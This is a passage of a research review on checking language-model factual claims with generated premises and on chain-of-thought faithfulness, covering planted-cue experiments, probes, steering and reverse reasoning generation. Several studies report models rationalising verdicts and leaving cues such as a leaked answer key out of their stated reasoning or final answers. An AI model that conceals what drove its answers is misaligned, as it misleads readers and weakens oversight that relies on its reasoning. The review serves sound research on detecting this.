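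An error that persists across 15 repetitions of a question might still conflict with the model's answers about related facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The researchers took 995 questions that a model answered correctly in all 30 attempts, then added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. They also tested models on roughly eight related facts for each question. Under pressure from other agents, the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5 32B, fell by 25.7 percentage points on the questions where its knowledge of the related facts was weakest, and by 16.0 points where it was strongest.

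So asking about related facts can reveal something that repeating the question does not. But Xu and colleagues measured the model's knowledge of related facts by checking its replies against known answers, which a detector doesn't have. They also studied only facts that the model already got right. The claims that need correcting are those the model gets wrong, and it may well know little about the facts related to them.

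Beliefs can also be consistent with each other because they share something other than truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that starts with a model's own true/false labels, removes contradictions, and retrains the model until the labels predict one another well. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods that also use no human labels. They used political statements, each labelled for accuracy and for political leaning. Most methods were meant to sort the statements by accuracy but sorted them by leaning, because leaning was the more prominent feature to the model. These methods label whole datasets rather than argue about single claims, but a tree of premises could go wrong in a similar way, because premises that share a political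 slant can all agree with each other and with a false claim.

Using a second model may help. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues took a detector that uses a model's internal activity and added the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B as it read the answers. This raised the detector's AUROC on one model's self-consistent errors from 82.5% to 87.9%. The gain may not carry over to a belief tree, which works from scores, but the low overlap in errors is a good reason to let one model write the premises and another score them.

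### How well the method detects errors

Hou and colleagues tested the full method on three sets of machine-written text: biographies (Wikibio-GPT3), answers to science questions (FELM-Science), and text on a wider range of topics (FactCheckGPT). They compared it with the plain confidence score, chain of thought, and SelfCheckGPT, which has the model write 20 more responses and checks whether they conflict with the statement. The figures are AUROC percentages.

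| Dataset and model | Asking directly | Chain of thought | SelfCheckGPT | Belief Tree Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikibio-GPT3, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 71.3 | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Wikibio-GPT3, Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 72.0 | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| FELM-Science, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.5 | 56.3 | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| FELM-Science, Llama 3 8B | 76.1 | 61.6 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| FactCheckGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 66.5 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
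| FactCheckGPT, Llama 3 8B | 71.9 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 73.9 |

The tree beat asking directly in all six comparisons. Hou and colleagues report that it improved on the best rival by 3% to 9% across two measures. On AUROC, it led by 0 to 3.4 percentage points on science and general topics but lost to SelfCheckGPT on biographies. The other measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when a detector finds false statements without flagging many true ones. The tree's lead on this measure was larger, reaching 6.6 points on FELM-Science.

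Chain of thought did badly on the science answers, even though the model wrote its reasoning before its verdict and the researchers combined 20 attempts. With that prompt, the models tended to call almost everything true. Writing the reasons first is evidently not enough for the reasons to correct the verdict, at least in models of that generation.

The text in those three tests came from other models. In another test, Llama 3 8B wrote biographies and then checked its own statements, which is a harder test of the assumption that errors are sporadic. The tree scored 76.5%, compared with 67.7% for asking the model directly. A much simpler method, based on the probabilities of the words in the text, scored 75.8% and did better than the tree on the precision-recall measure.

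None of these results isolates the premises. For that, Hou and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on FELM-Science with one way of generating statements at a time:

| Version | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.1% | 52.3% |
| Corrections only | 77.4% | 47.5% |
| Asking directly, no tree | 75.5% | 37.2% |
| Premises only | 70.2% | 30.7% |
| Decomposition only | 67.9% | 31.2% |

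With premises alone, the detector was 5.3 points worse than simply asking the model whether the statement was true. We would expect this if the model often wrote premises to fit a mistaken verdict. But part of the loss may come from the calculation, because decomposition alone did even worse and doesn't require the model to argue for a side. Unlike the full method, the premises-only version also had to handle claims containing several facts without first splitting them.

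The full method beat corrections alone by 1.7 points, so premises and decomposition together seem to add a little. Hou and colleagues did not report a version with corrections and decomposition but no premises, which would have shown what the premises contribute. The comparison also covers only one dataset and one model.

Apart from the calculation, corrections have the advantage of letting the model answer an open question, such as when Afigbo lived, without first having to declare the original statement true or false. Its answers can therefore differ from the statement and from each other.

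The program also gives corrections more weight. After tuning on the biographies, it treats a correction as if its score of 1 would have gone to 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones. The three alternative lifespans for Afigbo lower the original dates from 0.67 to about 0.12, whereas three refuting premises scored 0.95 would lower them only to 0.37. Some of that drop is unjustified, because the formula treats the three corrections as separate pieces of evidence although at most one of them can be right.

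### Later work on the same idea

Later studies changed the method instead of repeating the experiment, so the result for premises alone still comes only from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Several avoid asking the model for a verdict first.

*IUQ* (2026) checks long answers by asking the model separate questions about each statement. The model answers without seeing the original text, then estimates how far its new answers contradict the original. Because it has no verdict to justify when it answers, the method resembles correction more than giving premises. But the same model still judges the contradictions, and a mistake the model makes consistently will appear in both the original text and the new answers.

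*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tested uninformative sentences rather than related facts. It put a sentence on the same topic before a question and measured how much the answers changed. For example, a question about which record the singer Rosalía released in 2019 began with the remark that an artist might release a record in any year. Averaged over 16 models, the stability of the answers predicted correctness on short factual questions with an AUROC of 82.3%, compared with 79.2% from repeating the unchanged question and 49.0% from asking the models how confident they were. A premise may therefore change a model's answer partly because it is extra text, regardless of its content. Experiments on premises would need neutral sentences as a comparison to rule this out.

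Another weakness was the number of requests to the model, which multiplies with each extra layer. Hou and colleagues name this as their method's main limitation. The probability calculation takes little time by comparison. *FactCorrector* (2026), which uses a similar calculation to correct long answers, solved each case in under 0.05 seconds.

The most direct later evidence that generated statements can improve a verdict comes from *Commonsense on Demand* (2025). Its task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, which often depends on everyday knowledge that neither sentence mentions. Background knowledge can help with this task more easily than with deciding whether a claim about the world is true. Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss-120b wrote background statements before giving a verdict, and the system used those statements only when they were judged factual. Accuracy improved on every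 dataset with both models.

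## The case that premises merely justify a verdict already reached

The statements a model generates can correct its verdict only if it hasn't already settled on one. Many researchers suspect that models often settle on an answer first and then rationalise it.

Premises are a pure rationalisation if a different verdict would have led the model to write different premises, but different premises would not have changed the verdict. Many real cases lie in between, because a model may lean towards "false" at first and then shift away from it partway through writing its reasons.

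Published definitions disagree about whether rationalisations are unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) treats them as unfaithful by definition, and separates them from reasoning that fails because of gaps or contradictions. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines them only by timing, as reasoning produced after the conclusion, so they can still be faithful. The second definition suits premise lists better, because a fact that shaped the verdict can reappear in a premise written afterwards.

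Most experiments on rationalisation use chain of thought, where the reasons come before the answer and could change it. If even those reasons often have no effect on the answer, premises written after a verdict deserve less trust still as an explanation of how the model reached it.

### Planted cues and reversed questions

Researchers can test for rationalisation by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer. They keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. The cue very probably caused the switch. If the model never mentions the cue in its stated reasons, those reasons leave out something that helped to produce the answer.

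Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. Their cues, which included answers suggested by a supposed expert, shifted the models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried the test on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the cue 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time.

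Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Written cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the increase to blunter cues, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement.

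The results depend heavily on the standard used to assess the reasoning. For the main figures, a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning presented the cue as something the answer depended on. A second method first searched for telltale words, then used judge models only for the remaining cases.

| What the cue told the model | Acknowledged, by the judge model | Acknowledged, by word search first |
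|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor suggests that models nearly always mentioned the professor but often reasoned as if they had reached the answer independently. The first row is the most relevant to premise lists, because telling a model that it has already chosen an answer resembles asking it to defend its own verdict. Models acknowledged this cue least often in their reasoning.

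*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) avoids planted cues, which are artificial, by asking models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself, and its two sets of reasons show how it reached the contradictory answers.

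For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When they asked whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

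In other pairs, the models changed the facts instead of the argument, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates. In both patterns the premises vary to suit the answer, which is what the first question in the definition is meant to detect.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as rationalisation only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards yes or no for that type of comparison. By this standard, GPT-4o mini rationalised on 13.49% of 4,834 pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget rationalised on only two pairs (0.04%). With the largest budget its rate rose slightly, because it invented reasons for a yes or no on some questions it had declined to answer with the short budget.

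These rates are low, but the method detects a rationalisation only when it leads to a contradiction. A model that gets both questions right could have settled both answers in advance and would still pass the test as faithful. The contradictions might also arise without rationalisation, if rewording a question leads the model to recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain all of them, partly because they could detect some of the models' lean towards yes or no in their internal activity before any reasoning began.

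Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to how researchers interpret planted cues. A short explanation cannot list everything that influenced an answer, so one that omits the cue may be incomplete rather than wrong. If so, a model given more attempts should sometimes mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. Extra attempts hardly helped these three models when the cue was in metadata or visual markers. The figures are rough because the judge model used to detect mentions found only 31% of those the researchers identified by hand.

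Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether an unmentioned cue can act through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the cued answer after question x and reasoning c. Write x′ for the question with the cue added and c′ for the reasoning that the model writes in response to x′. Averaged over questions:

Direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is measured by adding the cue while keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect is measured by removing the cue while keeping the reasoning written under its influence. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore helped change the answer, even though it never mentioned the professor.

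This is a good defence of chain of thought, but it does not apply to premises the model writes after its verdict, because their indirect effect on that verdict is always zero.

### Reading the answer before the reasons

Before a model selects each word, it converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, its internal activity. Researchers can fit a formula, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as the model's eventual answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used probes on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which answered four kinds of yes-or-no question.

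The researchers recorded each model's activity at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They averaged the activity over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. On a new question, the more closely the activity points in this direction, the more likely the model is to answer "yes".

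| Task | How well the probe predicted the answer (AUROC) | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 99.3% to 99.8% | −0.2 points |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 98.8% to 100% | 1.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 80.8% to 96.1% | 9.4 points |
| Does this statement follow from these clues? | 68.8% to 87.8% | 9.7 points |

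On the first two tasks, the answer was almost fully predictable before the reasoning started, and the reasoning barely improved accuracy. The logic puzzles were less predictable, presumably because the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote. The sports task is the closest to checking a factual claim, since it requires knowing, for example, which sport a player plays. The probes predicted the answer well on this task, but reasoning still raised accuracy by about nine points, so a model can apparently lean toward an answer early and still write useful premises.

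A probe can predict an answer from activity that doesn't cause it. The researchers therefore took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activity towards the wrong answer by adding a multiple of the probe's direction at every word it wrote. For every model and task, this flipped more answers than an equally strong push in a random direction. The difference was largest in the bigger models, where random pushes left most answers unchanged.

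The reasoning that accompanied the flipped answers is the most useful part of the experiment. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, decided whether each piece of reasoning contained a false premise and whether the answer followed from the premises. To check the judge's consistency, the researchers drew 200 cases at random, which its first round of labels divided like this:

| Fault in the reasoning | The paper's name for it | Example | Share of the 200 |
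|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Confabulation | The model calls the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player, to support a wrong "yes" | 23.5% |
| The answer doesn't follow from true premises | Non-entailment | The model notes that limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejects the statement that limes are the cheapest | 20% |
| Both faults | Hallucination | The model misreports two clues about the order of three birds, then rejects a statement that the clues imply | 54% |
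| Neither | Sound reasoning | The judge's mistake, since every answer was wrong | 2.5% |

Confabulation should worry anyone who reads a list of premises, because the argument holds together and its only fault is a fact invented to fit. A reader can see that the conclusion about limes doesn't follow, but has to know who Messi is to notice the invented fact.

The shares are little guide to how often such faults occur in ordinary use, because the researchers forced all these errors. Reasoning with both faults became more common as the push grew stronger, so some of it probably comes from damage to the model rather than rationalisation. When GPT-5 mini judged the 200 cases a second time, it put 81.5% of them in the same class. The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly. In those cases, the flip would not show that an early commitment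 had controlled the result.

The effect was much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe predicted its answers well only for anachronisms, and pushing the activity flipped hardly more answers than a random push did. The researchers suggest that reasoning models do more of the deciding while they reason.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes to predict whether a planted cue would change a model's answer. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, one of them in its thinking mode, and excluded replies whose reasoning mentioned the cue. Before the model had written anything, the probes predicted this with an AUROC between 65% and 82%.

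They also tested how well probes and GPT-5 nano could distinguish answers that a cue had changed from answers that only happened to agree with it. Probes that used the model's activity before it began reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which read all of the reasoning. Probes that used the activity at the end of the reasoning did better. A stronger reader might find more in the text, but GPT-5 nano detected the cue's influence no better from the written reasons than the probes did from the model's activity before it wrote them.

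*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B behaved differently on easy and hard questions. On questions that mainly required recall, probes could detect the final answer long before a model monitoring the text could identify it. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high cut up to 80% of the text at similar accuracy. On difficult graduate-level science questions it cut up to 30%, and Boppana and colleagues describe the reasoning there as genuine. The models backtracked almost only in replies where the probes showed a large shift in the answer the model favored.

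Many claims that people want checked, including the one about carrots, are closer to the recall questions. For those, a model has probably reached its verdict by the time it writes most of its reasons, whatever order the prompt asks for, but the reasons aren't necessarily unfaithful. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the belief was weak. Early commitment and misleading reasons may therefore be most common on different questions.

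### Deleting or changing the premises

If the verdict depends on a premise, removing the premise should sometimes change the verdict. "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tests this by cutting off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asking for its answer. Once the answer stops changing, the remaining sentences are probably post-hoc.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* made two larger changes to reasoning that had led to correct answers, with 50 examples for each model and task. One change replaced all the reasoning with three dots. At most 20% of answers changed for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions involved sport, where Gemma 2 9B changed its answer 52% of the time. For the other change, GPT-5 edited the reasoning slightly so that it pointed to the opposite answer. On the anachronism task, this changed between 52% and 78% of answers,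 whereas removing the reasoning had changed only 2% to 14%.

The models' verdicts did not depend on their own reasons, but they often changed in response to contrary ones. This leaves some room for the view that premises can correct a verdict, since a premise for the other side might overturn one reached early. A model that writes only reasons that support its verdict will not produce that premise, so it has to come from somewhere else.

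Zaman and Srivastava removed the reasoning only where it did not mention a planted cue. If that reasoning were pure rationalisation, removing it should not have changed the answer. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in about 60%. The same reasoning can therefore fail a test of whether it mentions the cue and pass a test of whether removing it changes the answer.

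Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn removal into a score, which they call Necessity. Let p be the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning and q the probability of the same answer when the model has to skip the reasoning:

Necessity = (log p − log q) ÷ −(log p + log q)

A score near 0 means the reasoning made little difference, and a score near 1 means the answer depended on it. But the formula is very sensitive when both probabilities are high. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 0.83, although the model would nearly always give the same answer. A fall from 0.90 to 0.10, which would usually change the answer, scores 0.91. A single score is therefore hard to interpret, and Liu, Williams-King and colleagues compare each model's scores with those of a healthy baseline.

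Researchers could apply any of these tests to a verdict-first list only by giving the edited list back to the model and asking for a new verdict. That would measure whether the premise can influence the model's verdict, but not whether it influenced the original one.

Deleting one premise may also fail to show its importance. Suppose a model judges the carrot claim false both because most people get enough vitamin A and because it has read that the story was wartime propaganda. If either reason is enough on its own, deleting one at a time leaves the verdict unchanged, and a careless tester might conclude that neither mattered.

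### Giving the model the answer

The most direct way to produce a rationalisation is to supply the answer and ask for reasons. Mirtaheri and Belkin did almost exactly this with one of their three cues. They inserted a reply in which the model appeared to have chosen an option, then asked it to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. This cue changed a model's answer more often than the other two, which were an expert's opinion and a label marking the correct choice. It is also the cue most like a verdict-first prompt, except that the researchers chose the verdict.

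The model in that experiment could have disowned the inserted answer, but it often argued for it, even when it would not have reached that answer on its own. A model that gives a hasty wrong verdict and then has to list premises is in much the same position.

Some developers have many questions with good answers but no worked reasoning, so they deliberately give a model both the question and the answer and ask it to write the reasoning between them. They then train other models on the result. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how far the supplied answer shapes that reasoning. They used three measures and 10,000 questions from a public site where people compare chatbots.

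The first is how many of the answer's distinctive words reappear in the reasoning, leaving out words that were already in the question. The second follows the writing itself. At each step, the model's uncertainty about the next word is its entropy, H. With Q for the question, A for the answer and R for the reasoning written so far, the measure is the average over all steps of:

H(next word given Q and R) − H(next word given Q, A and R)

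If four continuations were equally likely without the answer and two with it, the uncertainty would fall from 2 bits to 1, and that step would contribute 1 bit. In the earlier notation for verdicts and premises, this compares P(R given C) with P(R given C and V), one word at a time. The third measure is how much more probable a model finds the answer when its input includes the reasoning. Good reasoning also makes an answer more probable, so only an unusually high score is suspicious.

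An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues compared a mild and a stronger version of that instruction with a neutral prompt and with their own method. The scores below are on a common scale, where higher scores mean more dependence on the answer. The last column gives the share of texts that scored low on both the second and third measures, which is typical of reasoning written without the answer.

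| Prompt | Shared words | Influence during writing | Answer recoverable from reasoning | Resembles unaided reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Hide the answer, stronger wording | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

The instruction to hide the answer slightly reduced the number of shared words but increased the answer's influence during writing. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep thinking of one. A model has to keep track of the answer to avoid giving it away. This explanation is a hypothesis that these scores alone cannot confirm.

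In the method that worked better, the model first writes a skeleton of the reasoning. Each step has one of eight labels, such as planning, retrieval, inference or backtracking, and a short description that leaves out the result. For example, a step might say "calculate the ratio" without giving the ratio. The model then expands the skeleton into full reasoning. Because the model can see the answer throughout, this method reduces the answer's influence but doesn't remove it, and 45% of the texts still failed to resemble unaided reasoning.

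Peng and colleagues then trained models on each kind of reasoning. On an open-ended test called ArenaHard, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on the neutral version, 56.3 with skeletons, and 59.5 when a specially trained teacher model wrote the skeletons and the reasoning. On competition mathematics, its score fell from 70.0% before this training to 33.3% with the neutral version, 40.0% with skeletons, and 44.2% with the teacher. The training questions contained little mathematics of that kind, which accounts for part of the drop, but the score fell less when the reasoning depended less on the answer.

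Someone designing a premise prompt could borrow this idea by first asking the model which questions bear on the claim, instead of telling it to ignore its verdict. For the claim about carrots, these might be what the eye needs to see in the dark, whether carrots supply it, and whether anyone lacks it. A model that had judged the claim false would then have to write something about people who lack vitamin A. Peng and colleagues tested long reasoning, not lists of premises, so it remains to be seen whether this works.

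### How much a list of premises reveals about the model

Chain of thought and a list of premises differ in length, purpose and order, so percentages measured for one may not apply to the other. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared reasons given before the answer with reasons given after it. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages, either reasoning first or giving an answer and then a concise justification. GPT-5 mini then predicted how the same model would answer another question about the same passage.

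Seeing the justification a model wrote after its answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, while seeing its chain of thought raised that share by 18.4 to 24.0 points. The reasons a model gives after a verdict therefore help little in predicting how it will judge the next claim.

The comparison puts the justifications at some disadvantage, because the prompt asked for concise ones, while the chains of thought could include more of the passage. Most of the chains of thought's advantage seems to come from this extra content. Reasoning by Llama 3 8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The reasoning mostly helped GPT-5 mini understand the passage, and helped it less to understand the model that wrote the reasoning.

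When a reasoning model lists premises after its verdict, they may summarise considerations in its thinking that shaped the verdict. For these models, it is more useful to compare the listed premises with the thinking.

### When a rationalised premise is still useful

A defender of premise lists can accept all of this and say that it doesn't matter, because justifying a claim is different from explaining how someone came to believe it. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a pattern and find the proof years later. The proof is no worse for leaving out how the guess came about. Similarly, a reader can look up a premise about beta-carotene and use it, however the model came to write it.

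Committing to an answer early can also be sensible. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* points out that a model that is confident and right would waste effort by working the answer out again, and may do well to trust its first answer over a mistake in its reasoning. The faults in the steering experiment appeared when the first answer was wrong.

This reply is right about single premises. But no further fact can undo a correct proof, and few claims about the world have support that conclusive. If a model judges the carrot claim true, a verdict-first prompt can produce a list of true premises about beta-carotene that leaves out the people who gain nothing from it.

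Checking the premises doesn't solve the problem, because a reader can't check the ones the model left out. Suppose half of the claims a model judges true are true, and it can find three true supporting premises for 90% of those and for 60% of the false ones. Three verified premises then raise the chance that a claim is true from 50% to only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. A reader who has verified all three may well feel much surer than that.

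A list of premises can also omit what produced the verdict. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), looked separately at the thinking and the final answers of the same 12 reasoning models. In 10,506 cases, the final answer matched the wrong answer that a cue had suggested. In 55.4% of these cases, the thinking mentioned the cue but the final answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the final answer did in 0.5%.

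Young searched for keywords, some of them as common as "source" or "evaluation", so the exact shares are uncertain. But chance matches would not explain why, when only the thinking or only the final answer mentioned the cue, it was almost always the thinking. When the cue was a professor's opinion, 38.7% of the final answers left out what the thinking had mentioned, compared with 62.7% for a leaked answer key and 72.2% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. GPT-OSS-120B followed cues in 819 cases and mentioned them in its thinking 93% of the time, but none of its final answers contained any of the keywords.

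These omissions matter most to someone who relies on the model for many claims. Each time, that person reads reasons about the subject and cannot tell from them that the verdict would have been different if the prompt had named another answer.

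## The case for arguing both answers

A model that gives premises only for its own verdict leaves out those that might overturn it. Two-sided prompting requests premises for both answers, so the reasons that appear no longer depend on which answer the model chose.

Suppose a model would call the carrot claim false 95 times in 100. A verdict-first prompt would produce supporting premises in only five of 100 replies, while a two-sided prompt would produce them in all 100. In the earlier notation, the two-sided prompt draws its supporting list from P(R given C and "true") and its opposing list from P(R given C and "false"). Neither expression includes P(V given C), the model's own verdict, though a tendency toward one verdict can still make one list better than the other.

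### What happened when people listed reasons

Psychologists tried this on people long before language models existed. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) started from evidence that people are too sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions. In earlier studies, people who said they were 90% sure were right only about 75% of the time, and people who claimed certainty were wrong about 20% of the time. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people look for reasons that support their chosen answer and neglect reasons that contradict it.

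Their questions had two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people answered some questions in the ordinary way, by choosing an answer and giving a probability from 0.5 to 1 that it was right. For ten more questions, they filled in a four-box table with reasons for and against each answer, and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7, before choosing an answer. They gave about three reasons per question.

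The table of reasons clearly improved people's calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. People were still somewhat overconfident, mostly in answers they rated at 0.9 or above.

In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote only one or two reasons. Koriat and colleagues later asked another 44 people to write one reason for each answer before choosing.

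| What people wrote | When they chose an answer | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| All the reasons they could find, for and against both answers | Afterwards | Clear improvement |
| One reason supporting their answer | Beforehand | None |
| One reason contradicting their answer | Beforehand | Improvement, but a smaller one |
| One supporting and one contradicting reason | Beforehand | Slight and not statistically significant |
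| One reason for each answer | Afterwards | None |

The condition in the last row, which is the closest to a prompt that asks for one premise after "True, because" and one after "False, because", made no difference. When people wrote a supporting and a contradicting reason together, the second often only qualified the first. Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing even one supporting reason may establish the bias unless people also look for every reason against their answer. If models behave the same way, a two-sided prompt should ask for several premises on each side, perhaps in separate requests so that neither list depends on the other.

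The strength ratings show another limit. In the first experiment, people's confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they gave for their chosen answer, but 0.00 with the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer. Writing out the other side seems to have lowered people's confidence overall, but by no more on questions where the other side was strong.

Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), citing two studies from 1982 and 1992, report in *Option fixation* that later researchers had difficulty replicating the benefit of listing reasons. They had people judge the answers separately instead. After choosing, each person saw the question again with only one of the answers and gave the probability that it was true, as if the other answer did not exist, then did the same for the other answer. This reduced overconfidence in both experiments. Sieck and colleagues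 think people normally build an explanation for whichever answer feels more familiar and hardly consider the other.

*Insightful or Wishful* (2010) describes a study outside the laboratory in which some lawyers had to give reasons why they might not achieve their stated goals, and their calibration did not improve. The human evidence therefore gives only modest support to listing reasons, and somewhat better support to judging each answer on its own.

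### Maieutic prompting

Jung and colleagues developed their "True, because" and "False, because" prompts into a method called maieutic prompting, named after Socrates' practice of questioning people until contradictions ruled out their bad hypotheses. They say that naming the answer in the prompt makes the model consider an answer it would otherwise ignore and makes its explanations more specific. For example, given "War cannot have a tie? True, because", GPT-3 wrote that a war always has a victor and a loser.

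The model writes three premises for each answer. For each premise, the program asks the model whether it is true and whether its negation is true. The program can create the negation by adding "It is wrong to say that" to the front of the premise. A premise passes if the model accepts one version and rejects the other. GPT-3 could fail on very simple statements. For example, it accepted both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero".

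If a premise passes, the program doesn't expand it further. If the premise fails, the program treats it as a new claim and asks for one reason why it is true and one why it is false. The tree stops at this second level, so it contains at most 18 statements besides the claim. The program then deletes every branch ending in a statement that failed the test.

Each statement left at the end of a branch gets a belief weight. If the model gives "True" the probability p for the statement and n for its negation, then:

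Belief weight = (p − n) ÷ (p + n)

With p = 0.82 and n = 0.18, the weight is 0.64. If the model is equally likely to accept a statement and its negation, the weight is 0, even when both probabilities are high. This is an advantage over the plain confidence score, which would be high in that case.

An entailment model then checks whether each premise implies or contradicts the claim. If a premise implies the claim, the program adds the rule "if this premise is true, the claim is true". If it contradicts the claim, the program adds the rule "if this premise is true, the claim is false". Each rule has a weight of 1. A solver then looks for truth values for the claim and all the premises that satisfy the rules with the largest total weight. Computer scientists call this problem weighted maximum satisfiability, or MAX-SAT.

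Jung and colleagues use the claim that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars. After "False, because", the model writes that Kirk is a character in Star Trek. Suppose that this premise has the weight of 0.64 calculated above. Suppose also that after "True, because" the model invents the premise that Kirk commands a starship in the Star Wars films, and gives it a probability of 0.60 and its negation 0.30. Its weight is then 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or 0.33. (All these numbers are made up for illustration.)

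The solver has four constraints to satisfy: the two premises, weighted 0.64 and 0.33, and the two rules that link them to the claim, each weighted 1. If a rule's premise is false, the rule counts as satisfied whether the claim is true or false.

| Claim | Star Trek premise | Starship premise | Weight satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | 0.64 + 1 + 1 = 2.64 |
| True | False | True | 0.33 + 1 + 1 = 2.33 |
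| True or false | False | False | 1 + 1 = 2.00 |
| True or false | True | True | 0.64 + 0.33 + 1 = 1.97 |

Both remaining combinations score lower, so "false" wins by 2.64 to 2.33. The entailment model might also label the two premises contradictory, but the resulting rule would add 1 to both leading totals without changing the result.

The claim has no belief weight of its own, so the calculation doesn't include the model's direct opinion about Kirk and Star Wars. But the number of premises affects the result. If the model wrote a second supporting premise with a weight of 0.33, "true" would win by 3.66 to 3.64, even if the new premise only reworded the first. Jung and colleagues reduce this problem by starting with three premises for each answer, but the negation test can delete more from one side than from the other.

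### How much of the gain came from arguing both sides

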